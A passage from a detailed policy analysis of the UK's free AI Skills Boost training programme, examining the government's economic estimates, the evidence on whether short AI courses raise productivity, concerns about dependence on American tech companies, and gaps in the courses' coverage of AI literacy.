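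DSIT estimated the £7.7 billion from the training and the £140 billion separately, with different methods, so the training can't be said to account for one-eighteenth of the £140 billion. Some of the £7.7 billion may already be counted in the larger figure, since trained workers would be using AI in firms that the OECD's model includes.

### The rival figure of £400 billion

Ministers and the programme's partners have also used a figure almost three times as large. The January press release gave £140 billion near the top, but it also quoted Maureen Costello of Google Cloud, who spoke of "over £400 billion in growth by 2030" and called AI training key to achieving it. Sue Duke of LinkedIn used the same figure.

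The £400 billion estimate comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a study that Google commissioned from the research consultancy Public First. Google's own summary, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), added that the gain would come "under the right conditions". The estimate then entered official use in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers. The plan said that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030" and named Public First's study only in a footnote.

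In October 2025, the UK government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* credited the estimate to the Action Plan without mentioning that it came from Public First's study for Google. The headline also presented Public First's estimate of AI's value to the economy as the size of a skills gap, which nobody had measured. Readers could not tell that the number came from research paid for by a company that sells AI and is a founding partner in the training programme.

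Google's funding doesn't make the estimate wrong. Public First published an outline of its method. It took 17,000 work tasks from the same American database that the OECD used, and had a language model estimate how likely AI was to at least halve the time each one took. It then worked out the share of each occupation that AI could automate, converted the results to British jobs and assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years.

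The outline omits the most important detail, which is how much of that effect arrives by 2030. It is also not entirely clear what the £400 billion measures. Public First calls it "value", equates it to annual growth of 2.6% and expects it to bring in £200 billion of revenue for public services. That revenue is half of the £400 billion, but taxes take well under half of British national income, so the two figures probably cover different periods or use different definitions. HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report* noted that the estimate leaves out the impact on some jobs and businesses.

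If the £400 billion is extra output in 2030, the biggest difference from DSIT's figure is how quickly firms adopt AI in their core business. It would be 14% of DSIT's forecast GVA for that year, compared with 5% for £140 billion. To get 14% from DSIT's method, even with the rapid scenario's software, about 63% of firms would have to be using AI in their core business by 2030, compared with 22% in the rapid scenario. Google now expects only half the £400 billion if the UK does not close its gap in adoption, according to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*.

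In January 2025 the UK government used a third figure, citing an IMF estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth and valuing this at an average of up to £47 billion a year. This is about a third of £140 billion, even though the IMF's estimate of extra growth is higher than the OECD's. The likely reason is that £47 billion is the additional output from one year's extra growth, while £140 billion is what six years of extra growth would add up to by 2030.

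### Whether the figure belonged in a training announcement

There is a decent case for citing the figure when explaining why AI training matters. The government wants people to learn about AI so that firms will adopt it, and £140 billion is an estimate of what adoption could be worth. Some evidence links skills to adoption. Bellon and colleagues compared countries and found that skills explained more of the variation in firms' use of AI than infrastructure or openness to trade did. In DSIT's survey, limited skills and expertise was one of the two most common reasons for not using AI. The wording in January also did attach the figure to adoption.

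But people reading an announcement headed "Free AI training for all" will naturally take any sum of money it mentions as the benefit of the training. DSIT had a figure for the training's benefit but left it out of the press release, along with the lower end of the wider range. The government has been more careful in at least one later document. Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gives the full range of £55 billion to £140 billion and presents it as a gain from adoption.

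A more basic objection is that firms would adopt a great deal of AI without the programme, so the benefit of the training is only the extra adoption it causes. In DSIT's survey, the other common reason firms gave for not using AI was that they saw no need for it, and 51% of all businesses thought AI was not relevant to them. A 20-minute course for their staff may not change that. Even if the training had an enormous effect and moved the whole country from the medium scenario to the rapid one, that would be worth £24 billion in 2030 on DSIT's figures, about a sixth of the £140 billion in the press release.

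Bellon and colleagues reach a similar sum for a different kind of training. In their model, a policy that halved the extra pay AI specialists earn would raise output by a further 0.8% after five years, or about £24 billion. That would take roughly 27% more specialists, such as engineers and data scientists. The researchers welcome the government's short introductory courses but doubt they will be enough to build such skills on the scale firms need.

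## Whether short AI courses change how people work

DSIT's estimate that the training could add over £7.5 billion a year depends on trained workers producing 1% more. For that to happen, a person has to finish a course, use AI more often or more skilfully because of it, and so get more done. The extra work then has to give the employer more to sell or the worker higher pay. Researchers have good evidence that AI helps people do some tasks faster or better, but very little on whether a short course changes how people use it.

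### The IMF's wage premium

DSIT's explainer supports the 1% with two sources. One is an IMF paper, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, which DSIT cites as showing that AI skills carry a wage premium of about 7.5% to 8% in the UK. The premium is the pay gap between jobs that ask for AI skills and other jobs in the same occupation. If an accounting job that asks for AI skills pays £43,000 and a similar job that doesn't ask for them pays £40,000, the premium is 7.5%.

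Comparing jobs within an occupation removes the effect of, say, programmers earning more than shop assistants. But employers who ask for AI skills may be more profitable, and the people they hire may be more experienced, so some of these jobs would probably pay well even without the AI requirement. An employer who pays £3,000 extra for AI skills is likely to want more than a foundation course teaches. The premium also depends partly on scarcity, so few employers would need to pay more for a badge that 10 million people held.

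DSIT allowed for some of this by assuming a gain of 1%, about an eighth of the premium. That is a large reduction, but DSIT did not base it on any study of training. The IMF's figures would be the same even if a 20-minute course had no effect on output.

### Using AI and learning to use it

DSIT's other source, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), covers experiments with consultants, web developers, customer service agents and other workers. Researchers randomly choose some people to use generative AI and compare them with people without access to it. This comparison is good evidence of how AI affects their work, though the reviewers warn that controlled experiments often lack realism. However, it doesn't measure the effect of training. To test a course, researchers would have to give everyone the same tools and teach only half of them.

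The larger workplace trials have the same limit. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month trial of 7,137 workers, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. Those who received it were free to ignore it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises three trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which access to a coding assistant raised completed code changes by 26%.

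People can also gain a lot from AI without training. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant improved performance, especially among less educated people. Everyone then did a second exercise without AI. Those who had used the assistant heavily did much better on this exercise only if they had also put sustained effort into the first task. This suggests that courses are more likely to help if learners have to work through real problems than if they can just click through.

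### Trials of AI training

Few studies directly test whether AI training changes how people work. No published randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the output of workers who received training with that of workers who didn't. Three studies come close.

The study most favourable to the programme is an experiment by Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. People comparable to early-career office workers studied a technical subject on their own, with either traditional materials or a language model. How much they improved depended on their skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict it. Skills England's benchmark includes two similar skills, writing clear instructions and checking output for errors, so it seems to cover the right things. Anand and Idan advise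 firms to combine access to AI with short "micro-training" in these skills, but their finding that skilled users did better doesn't show that brief training can teach those skills.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training at Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer. All 388 employees in the study already had Copilot. The morning group had a standard lesson on Copilot's features and writing prompts. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" that needs context and feedback, and practised refining their prompts. Each lesson was part of a session of no more than half a day. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about the company's use of AI, and the best documents from the afternoon group were better than the best from the morning group.

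These results warrant caution. Everyone in the experiment received a lesson, so it can't show whether either lesson was better than none. The groups worked at different times of day, only 210 people's documents were analysed, and the AI model that graded them was sensitive to their length. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

They did publish an unflattering result from the same day. Before the lessons, employees had worked in pairs on a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. The morning pairs worked however they liked. The afternoon pairs had to talk the plan through on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript, and they produced fewer and worse documents. Many could not connect to each other, and only 37 people used the method as intended.

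A trial at one of Europe's largest banks has a much better design. Alfaro and colleagues (2026) registered a plan, *Moving Laggards*, to divide about 10,000 employees at random into four equal groups. One group would get short AI training sessions, one would get emails encouraging them to use AI, one would get both and one neither. The training and emails were due to run from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and the trial to end in October. The researchers do not appear to have published results yet.

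The study's main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools. This measures use rather than output, so even good results on this measure would not show whether employees produce more. Someone who learns to write better prompts may also need fewer messages. Three of the investigators work for OpenAI. The researchers wrote in their registration that little is known about how workers in large companies adopt AI, and "even less about which interventions move adoption" among reluctant staff.

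One difficulty is that DSIT's assumed effect is small. Researchers often estimate the size of trial they need with a simple rule:

people per group ≈ 16 × (usual spread in output ÷ effect)²

If workers' output typically differs from the average by 30%, detecting a 1% gain takes 16 × (30 ÷ 1)² = 14,400 people in each group, or nearly 29,000 in all. AI Skills Boost is one of the few training schemes that big. A partner such as the NHS could invite a random half of its office staff to take a course now and the rest six months later, and compare the two groups' work during those six months.

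### From saved time to higher output

For DSIT's 1% to be right, roughly 36% of learners would have to start using AI because of the course. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* summarises a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which people who used AI chatbots reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, or an hour in a 37-hour week. The 36% figure (1 ÷ 2.8) assumes that new users would save the same share of their time and spend all of it on extra output.

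That is a large share, because many learners already use AI. In the ONS survey from mid-2026, 55% of working people said they used it for work or education. If learners resemble the workforce, about four in five of the remaining 45% would have to start using it. But AI tools are far better now than in 2024. If they save a new user 10% of their hours, only one learner in ten would have to start for a 1% gain, and a course may also help existing users. A 1% gain is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured how many learners change how they work.

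Whether a course changes how someone works also depends on their employer. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw (2026) analysed a November 2025 survey of Americans. Many workers thought AI training was important, but a significant share of employers did not yet provide AI tools or training in using them. Someone who finishes a course has little chance to use what they learned if their workplace lacks AI tools or bans them.

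Firms that do use AI often see no clear gain. People Matters, a trade publication, reported that 89% of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia saw no measurable effect on labour productivity over three years. Much of that period predates the current tools, and executives could easily miss a gain of 1%. Staff may also use the time they save to check their work or leave on time.

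### What stops training from working

Ameen followed the 2025 report on AI skills with *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (2026), a study of what makes AI training work or fail, published in partnership with Skills England on 10 June 2026. The UK government's launch announcement, *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*, said the study drew on "over 150 employers". Ameen (2026) counted "close to 150 organisations", and the participants included academics, policymakers and training providers. Ameen held 23 online workshops with them, ran a survey that received 536 responses, and wrote ten case studies.

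Participants often complained that courses were too general to apply to their own jobs. Other courses taught one product instead of skills that carry over to the next one, or moved too fast for people with weak digital skills. Many of the other problems lay with employers. Staff had no time to learn, managers did not set rules for using AI or show much interest in it, and poor data systems made the tools less useful. Firms also struggled to measure whether training had improved anything, which made the training easy to cut.

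Some organisations in the case studies took other approaches. At Vertis Media, a small creative company, staff share tools, experiments and failures with each other every week. Cast Consultancy, a construction firm, builds its training around specific tasks, such as preparing the safety application that a high-rise building needs before work can start.

The study is more useful on why training fails than on how well it works. Half of the organisations surveyed said AI training had increased productivity and efficiency, but this is their own judgement, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. Ameen recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and acknowledges that the sample does not represent the whole economy. 97% of the respondents' organisations already used AI. The government was less careful, using the same survey to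 announce that "around 44% of workplaces now use AI every day". In the ONS survey that month, only 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI at all.

### AI Skills Boost and the six principles

Ameen condensed the findings into six principles for good AI training, with a checklist for each. The courses meet some principles much better than others.

| Principle | What the checklist includes | AI Skills Boost |
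|---|---|---|
| Practical | Practice on tasks from the learner's own job; when not to use AI | Partly: covers when to rely on AI, but the same six skills apply to every job |
| Reachable | Flexible timing, paid time to learn, personal support | Partly: free, online and open to beginners, but no paid time or tutor |
| Integrated | A fit with the employer's systems, rules and professional standards | Weak: learners study outside their employer's systems |
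| Modular | Short units that people can take at different levels | Strong |
| Expandable | Skills that transfer between tools; room for many more learners | Strong on numbers; transferable skills depend on the course |
| Sustainable | Updated content, later refreshers, checks on results | Weak: no published review date or refresher, though DSIT plans surveys |

The programme is strongest in what a website can offer someone studying alone and weakest where employers have to act. Even its main strength is limited, because the shortest foundation course takes 20 minutes, while Ameen recommends several "very short" modules of 30 to 90 minutes each for small firms and frontline staff. In the study's summary, Ameen also warns against treating AI skills as "a one-off course or a simple tool demonstration", which fairly describes how someone could earn the badge.

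An employer could fix much of this cheaply by giving staff a paid hour for the course, picking one real task to practise on afterwards, and returning to it after three and six months, as Ameen suggests. A foundation course would then be a reasonable first step. However, the six principles come mostly from what workshop participants said, and nobody appears to have tested whether training that meets them all produces better results than training that doesn't.

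### The £80 billion estimate and the case for paying employers

The Learning and Work Institute, an independent research organisation, wants the government to give employers a financial incentive to train people. In *Building an AI-ready workforce* (2026), published with the Rigby Foundation in September, it estimates the possible gain from AI at up to £80 billion by 2035.

*AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the modelling uses the OBR's central scenario for the economy. According to *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (Business Quarter, 2026), the modelling projects that productivity will rise by about 2.3% by 2035 if the country trains its workforce comprehensively. A 2.3% gain worth £80 billion implies an economy of roughly £3.5 trillion. The gain is modest compared with the OECD's forecast, which adds 4% by 2034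 even in its slow scenario.

The £80 billion includes the benefit of firms using more AI, so it is not an estimate of what training alone would add. The institute's report describes it as a gain from AI, but the institute promoted it under the headline "AI skills investment could add £80 billion to the UK economy". That headline may lead readers to credit training with the whole gain, as may citing £140 billion in an announcement about free courses. The £80 billion figure also assumes comprehensive training rather than a 20-minute introduction.

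The institute's YouGov survey supports its argument for incentives even without the £80 billion figure. In the survey, 85% of respondents said their organisations used AI, but only 18% said they used it extensively, with 25% saying so at large organisations and 11% at small ones. A worker can learn to draft emails with a chatbot without the firm's help, but extensive use usually requires the firm to reorganise work, connect its data and release people for training. Large firms can spread those costs over thousands of staff.

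British employers' investment in training fell by 26% after 2005, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Restoring adult skills attainment to 2010 levels could boost the economy*. Valero, Bahl and McNally (2026), in *Employer investment is heading the wrong way*, want to reverse the decline through a coordinated approach led by individual sectors.

The Learning and Work Institute's main proposal is a Skills Tax Credit. Its *Ambition skills* (2025) describes a credit that would encourage employers to invest in literacy, numeracy and learning up to level 5, one level below an honours degree. In October 2026, the institute's *Tax bills and investment in skills*, commissioned by the engineering skills body Enginuity, estimated that a credit could bring in £2.2 billion of extra investment.

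A well-known drawback of tax credits is that they also reward firms for training they would have bought anyway. The AI Skills Boost courses are already free, so a credit for course fees would change nothing. To help, the credit would have to cover staff wages during training and accept courses like these, which have no official level. The government does not appear to have adopted the idea.

### The £200 million package

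The government's £200 million for AI skills and adoption, announced on 8 June 2026, goes mostly to firms. The UK government described it as a package of "more than £200 million", made up of several schemes:

- £100 million to expand BridgeAI, the programme that originally paid for the AI Skills Hub. It will match British companies with British AI suppliers and help them with skills, practical problems and checking that systems are trustworthy.
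- £53 million for new projects, including more Tech Towns like Barnsley. This includes £4 million for scholarships and up to 50 industry placements for top university students.
- £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, an area chosen for AI infrastructure, to help local businesses adopt AI and train local workers.

Alongside the money, the government promised "Advisory Growth Labs", where firms and regulators will try out AI together, starting with legal services. It also published plans for adopting AI in particular industries. The UK government's *AI Champions AI adoption plans* (2026) says that success depends as much on workers' abilities, trust and organisational readiness as on access to the technology.

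BridgeAI and the labs supply some of the help with integration that a general online course cannot. With BridgeAI's help, a small manufacturer could choose a suitable tool, connect it to its own data and train staff to use it on real orders. The labs could give a law firm clearer rules about what its staff may do with AI.

However, the £200 million package comes to only £20 for each of the 10 million workers, about an hour's pay. Most people who take a foundation course will therefore work for firms that get nothing from the package. The government announced no money to cover staff time for training and no route to BridgeAI for firms whose staff have finished the courses.

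The June announcement may produce better evidence. The government is setting up an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, to track how AI is changing jobs and growth. More than 30 organisations agreed to share data on how they use AI and support their staff, and nine of them are AI Skills Boost partners, including BT, Accenture and Microsoft. If those partners also recorded which employees had taken a course and when, researchers could start comparing trained and untrained staff. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £10 million a year for related research on how AI will reshape jobs and industry.

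## Whether the programme makes the UK more dependent on US technology companies

Almost all of the free foundation courses come from American companies that also sell AI tools. Critics argue that the programme will therefore make the UK more dependent on those companies.

Tania Duarte and Elinor Carmi have made this case most fully. Duarte founded We and AI, a non-profit organisation that promotes AI literacy, and Carmi studies data politics at City St George's, University of London. They wrote two articles with other academics and campaigners in February 2026. One, Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, deals largely with digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run the technology it relies on without depending on foreign companies or governments. Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’*, are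 more concerned with the companies' influence over government. Together, the articles make an argument with four steps:

1. The foundation courses come from large American companies.
2. The courses teach people to use those companies' products.
3. People and their employers keep using the products they learned on.
4. That dependence harms the UK.

Duarte and Carmi want the government to support independent teaching about AI instead. We and AI works in that field, so they also have an interest in the outcome, though a far smaller one than the companies'.

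### How many of the courses are American

In both articles, Carmi and Duarte wrote that the 14 foundation courses came "exclusively" from big US organisations. This is slightly wrong. *Liz Kendall's (almost) all-American AI school* (The Pygge, 2026), a satirical column in the New Statesman, counted 13 courses from American companies and one from Sage, which is based in Newcastle. The magazine had at first made the same mistake, but corrected it on 28 January, nearly two weeks before Carmi and Duarte repeated it. Sage's course accounts for only 30 of the 2,250 minutes of training, or 1.3%.

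This seems to be the only published count by nationality, but the column wrongly attributes the £140 billion estimate to the partner companies and treats Accenture as American. Accenture does much of its business in the United States and lists its shares in New York, but its legal headquarters are in Dublin. Smith named it as one of the main course developers, so at least one of the 13 courses counted as American comes from a legally Irish company. Correcting this does little for the government's case, because a course from an Irish company doesn't make Britain any more self-reliant.

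Mexa Solutions' *UK Government Launches Free AI Training to Upskill 10 Million Workers* puts the number of course providers at eight. This table combines that figure with the column's count and the UK government's list of partners.

| | British | American | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course providers at launch | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Founding partners, June 2025 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Companies that joined in January 2026 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

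The British founding partners are Barclays, BT and Sage (the column counted only two), and Multiverse joined them in January. The government can fairly say British companies take part, but at the launch Sage was the only one of them that had written a foundation course. BT's chief executive, Allison Kirkby, described its role as helping staff and business customers to "find the right courses". Most of those courses will be American. Multiverse, which Euan Blair co-founded in 2016, trains apprentices, and much of its funding comes from American investors, according to The Pygge.

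The British share has probably risen since then. Sage now offers a second course, *AI Basics in 30 Days*, which leads to the badge and takes 10 to 15 minutes a day. If the rest of the list were unchanged, Sage would have two of the 15 courses and 13% to 18% of the teaching time. But the government does not appear to have published a new list, and IBM and Adobe have also offered more courses for the Hub, so the true share could be lower. The claim that the courses come overwhelmingly from American companies was correct in January and probably still is.

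### Whether the courses teach one company's products

The critics also wrote in Computer Weekly that the companies were "promoting and training on their platforms". The published course outlines give only limited support to this claim. Outlines are available for four of the five launch courses known by title, and for Sage's newer course.

| Course | What the outline covers | Products it names |
|---|---|---|
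| Google, *Introduction to Generative AI* | What generative AI is and how to build applications with it | Google's development tools |
| Accenture, *Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence* | Where AI came from, its effect on people and its future | None |
| Microsoft and Founderz, *Learn AI for Business Success* | Using AI to innovate and compete | None |
| Sage, *AI Fundamentals for Business* | Writing prompts, five approaches to using AI at work, the role of people | None |
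| Sage, *AI Basics in 30 Days* | Safety, marketing, administration, customers and business decisions | None |

The Accenture entry is based on OpenCourser's *Digital Skills*, a catalogue page for a course with the same title. The entry for Sage's first course is based on the company's own page, *AI in Business*. The remaining launch course is IBM's *Getting started with AI*, which seems from its title to be a general introduction.

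Some courses teach one product. *Gemini for Google Workspace*, one of the free courses that Patel listed, is about Google's own assistant. Microsoft's *AI Fluency* (2025), which is on the Open University's website, teaches people to use "tools like Copilot" for writing emails and planning projects. It is unclear whether either course leads to the badge.

A course with a general outline can still favour one company's products. An instructor at Google who wants to show what a chatbot can do will probably open Gemini, and a learner may then assume that Gemini is the normal choice. Companies can also promote AI without naming a product. *AI Skills 4 SMBs*, Founderz's web page for its course with Microsoft, tells small firms that 79% of leaders of similar businesses consider AI adoption key to staying competitive. The figure comes from Microsoft's Work Trend Index survey.

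Skills England's check does not settle the matter, because its benchmark neither requires a course to compare rival tools nor limits how much of it can be about the provider's own. The agency also has ties to some of the programme's partners. Its chair, Smith, sits on the Digital Skills Council with senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, according to Patel. That mix of members is normal for an advisory body on skills, but someone without those ties would be better placed to judge whether a course is really an advertisement.

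Teaching well-known products also makes practical sense, because learners will get more from practising on a tool their employer already uses. Many British offices use software from Microsoft or Google. A short demonstration in two different chatbots would keep most of that benefit and show learners that they have a choice.

### Whether learners become lasting customers

Carmi and colleagues argue that technology companies offer training to "lock in" people and organisations as customers, and that AI companies in particular need more users so that they can sell more subscriptions and advertising. Their main evidence is a Google slide that came out in an American court case. The slide is about getting Google's software into schools, and it reads, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life."

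The slide is good evidence of what Google hoped for, but it doesn't show that the plan worked. It is also about children, who may use the same software every school day for years, while an adult may spend 20 minutes on a foundation course.

A newer government scheme gives a better idea of how companies combine training with sales to adults. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) announced it on 1 December and described it as building on programmes such as AI Skills Boost. Seventeen companies are taking part, including five of the programme's founding partners: Barclays, BT, Google, Intuit and Microsoft. Their offers include:

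- Intuit: a free AI training module, initially for 15,000 small businesses, and 75% off its QuickBooks accounting software for a year.
- eBay: practical training and six more months of free access to ChatGPT Enterprise for people on its AI programme.
- Dell: two workshops and a 30-day trial of Microsoft 365.
- Xero: free webinars and 95% off its accounting software for six months.

Intuit is giving up nine months' fees on each customer who takes the discount, probably because it expects many of them to stay at full price. This is ordinary business, and small firms may benefit. But it shows that companies see free training and sales as parts of the same effort, as officials did when they included sales channels among the Hub's original aims. The department called the 17 companies "Britain's leading tech and finance firms", although at least nine of them are American.

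The AI Skills Boost courses do not come with these discounts, and nobody appears to have published a study that follows adults after a short company course to see what they buy. There are reasons to expect a small effect. Someone who has learned to write clear instructions for one chatbot can quickly switch to another, whereas accounting software is hard to leave because it holds years of a firm's records. Many learners, such as hospital nurses, also have no say in what software their employer buys. A self-employed plumber, however, can sign up for whatever the course used, so the lock-in argument is most plausible for the smallest firms, which the government particularly wants to reach.

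The American companies were also training large numbers of people without the programme. In the January announcement, Microsoft said it had trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK, and Google said it had trained 1.2 million people across Britain since 2015. The government has added publicity and an official badge, which may persuade cautious people to trust a company's course as they would a college's.

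### What harm dependence could do

The critics mention several kinds of harm, and the training contributes more to some than to others. One is that the American government could obtain British data. In Computer Weekly, they cite Microsoft's admission that US authorities can make American cloud companies hand over data wherever they store it. The best-known law on this is the Cloud Act of 2018, which requires companies to comply with valid American legal orders even if their servers are in London. Onwurah (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, asked Narayan in a March letter whether the government had discussed the law with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir. She also asked whether ministers planned to measure how much public service infrastructure depends on foreign cloud technology.

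A record of who finished an AI course is not very sensitive. The bigger risk is that workers will later paste customer or patient details into an American chatbot. Good training should reduce that risk, and Sage's 30-day course covers "what not to share" on its second day. A hospital's or bank's own contracts, not its staff's training, determine whether it keeps its data with an American company.

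Foreign companies or governments could also cut off access to AI tools or raise the price. Onwurah's letter mentions the American "entity list", which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Losing a chatbot would be a nuisance for someone who uses it to write newsletters, but much more serious for a hospital that had reorganised its work around it. Carmi and colleagues add that some AI companies make huge losses and may not last. Their example is OpenAI, which is not a partner in the programme. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are much less likely to go out of business.

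The state pays nothing for the courses, and the £4.1 million for the Hub went to PwC's British firm. The critics, however, wrote in Computer Weekly that the training came "at great public cost" and that money was leaving the country to fund big technology companies. Money would leave the UK if learners or employers bought American subscriptions afterwards. If 1% of the 10 million workers took out a £10-a-month subscription because of a course, they would spend £12 million a year. By comparison, the government has spent more than £10 billion with the programme's American partners over the past decade, or about £1 billion a year, according to figures from the data company Tussell cited by The Pygge. Buying from abroad isn't harmful in itself, since a firm that pays £120 for a tool and saves £500 of staff time is better off.

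The effect on British technology companies is harder to judge. Free courses with a government badge make it difficult for a small British training company to charge for something similar, and they introduce beginners to American brands first. But people who are comfortable with AI are more likely to buy from British companies that use it, such as Sage. The critics ask how training people on American tools will produce homegrown talent. It probably won't, but the courses teach basic tasks such as drafting emails, and the government has separate scholarships for AI engineers.

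The programme contributes most directly to the companies' influence over policy, because it gives them regular meetings with officials and places in working groups on how to badge and evaluate their own training. Carmi and colleagues worry that arrangements like this make the companies "key actors in governance", and ask how a partnership will affect legal cases against them. They cite an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 84% of people feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. The survey measures public distrust rather than the companies' influence, and nobody has shown that a partner got a softer rule by providing courses. Ministers can also still confront American companies, as Kendall did when she demanded that Elon Musk's X stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised deepfakes, though X is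 not a partner. The government could address the concern at little cost by publishing minutes of the partners' meetings.

### Kendall's speech on depending on other countries

Duarte and Carmi's group called Kendall's January speech "a lesson in contradictions". They wrote that she warned against depending on other countries and then set out a strategy of adopting technologies from overseas.

Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, called AI "far too important a technology to depend entirely on other countries", especially in defence, financial services and healthcare. She said Britain should concentrate on winning the race to adopt AI rather than try to outpace the United States or China in building data centres. She did not say that the technology should come from overseas. Earlier in the speech, she promised to "buy British wherever we can" and described a £500 million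 Sovereign AI Unit that would invest in British AI companies.

The two statements are consistent. A country can build its own technology for its armed forces and still let office workers use American chatbots, and the word "entirely" allows for many imports. The European's *Britain must shape AI future* quotes a narrower definition from Kendall's April speech at the defence research institute RUSI, where she said AI sovereignty means "reducing over dependencies" and becoming more resilient in "key national strategic priorities". In the same speech, she said Britain should keep its close relationship with the United States.

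The critics have a better case about how the policy works in practice. Two of the three areas Kendall named were financial services and healthcare, and the programme's partners include Barclays and the NHS. If their staff take the foundation courses, they will learn about AI mainly from American companies. That is an odd place to start if the aim is to make those two sectors less dependent, though it doesn't determine which systems Barclays or the NHS will buy.

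Burnham's government has taken a similar approach. In HM Treasury's October 2026 announcement on AI, Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", and the package included another £60 million for investment in British AI companies. It also included a laboratory to detect biological threats, which the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. As with the free courses, the government accepted an American contribution because it saves public money, even in an area that matters for national security.

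### Finland's alternative

The government's strongest reply is that the companies pay for the courses. This argument is weaker than it seems because most of the expense is in writing the courses, which a government could pay for once. Teaching 10 million people online does not cost much more than teaching 10,000.

A technology company helped to write Finland's well-known free AI course, *Elements of AI*, but the company, Reaktor, is Finnish and worked with a public university, the University of Helsinki. They launched the online course for the general public in 2018. ALMBoK's *AI Courses*, a directory of training, lists it as an introduction for non-experts that involves no programming or complicated mathematics, offered by the university and MinnaLearn, an education company. It is harder to establish how many people finish the course now, or whether they use AI differently afterwards.

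The course in its current form would not replace AI Skills Boost. It predates ChatGPT and explains how AI works and what it means for society, while Skills England's list is mostly about using AI tools in everyday work. A British university could write a course that covered both, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, already has a free mathematics course on the Hub. But learners would still need a chatbot to practise with, and most would use an American one.

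## What the courses leave out and whom they may miss

The foundation courses teach adults to operate AI tools. AI literacy also includes the understanding needed to judge, question or refuse a use of AI. However, *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, notes that there is little agreement on what the term means, and that many workplaces treat it as readiness for work.

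### Using AI to screen job applicants

Suppose a manager asks an office worker to use a chatbot to choose 20 interviewees from 200 applicants. A worker with the foundation skills could write a clear instruction, ask for a ranked list with reasons and check the chatbot's summaries against the CVs. The shortlist could still be unfair even if every summary were accurate. If 40 of the applicants have taken a career break and are as well qualified as the rest, about four of them should make the shortlist. If only one does, the chatbot may be marking people down for time they spent ill or raising children. The result could also be due to chance, but it is worth investigating before invitations go out.

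Checking the summaries one by one would not reveal this problem. To find it, the worker has to know that AI can disadvantage a whole group, and then compare the groups. Knowing some law also helps. Under British equality law, a selection method that puts women or disabled people at a disadvantage can be unlawful even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Data protection law also lets people contest important decisions made without real human involvement. A worker who knew this might suggest using the chatbot to schedule interviews but not to choose who gets one.

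A good course could teach much of this under "risks and consequences", one of the benchmark's six skills, but it would be hard to fit into 20 minutes.

### The open letters on AI literacy

Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data and AI. On 8 July 2025, a month after Starmer announced the training partnership, it coordinated an open letter to the government from 70 academics, campaigners and community members. According to Carmi and colleagues, the signatories wanted accessible teaching materials that were independent of individual companies and tools. They also wanted different communities to have chances to learn about AI in context, and to learn more than how to adopt and use it. The signatories asked for a meeting about designing public education together.

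The first reply to the open letter, published in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (Davies, 2025), was encouraging. Writing on 28 August, Feryal Clark, then the junior minister for AI, agreed that the country needed "more than technical training" and said DSIT was exploring how to expand independent courses from universities and civil society. She added that officials would be in touch about a meeting.

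The meeting never happened. Davies, who coordinated the letter, later said that ministerial reshuffles intervened and nobody arranged it, although the group chased the department. That sounds more like neglect than a decision to withdraw the offer, which is what the critics writing in Computer Weekly suggested when they said it "was rescinded". Five months after Clark praised independent learning, the government launched 14 foundation courses written by companies.

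In February 2026, several of the original signatories opened a new letter for signatures, asking the government to work with local British organisations to expand and sustain critical AI literacy programmes for everyone. This is a more direct request to support groups that already teach the subject, including some that the signatories work for. The government does not appear to have published a reply.

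The benchmark partly meets the campaigners' demands. FutureDotNow's list of 25 work tasks, which it revised after a review with DSIT, comes closer to meeting them.

| What a worker can do | Skills England's benchmark | FutureDotNow's list |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when AI suits a task | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise bias and threats to fairness | Only as part of general risks | Yes |
| Understand the need for human oversight | Only as part of general risks | Yes |
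| Consider AI's environmental impact | Only as part of general risks | Yes |
| Know their rights when an employer uses AI | No | Partly, through privacy and human rights |
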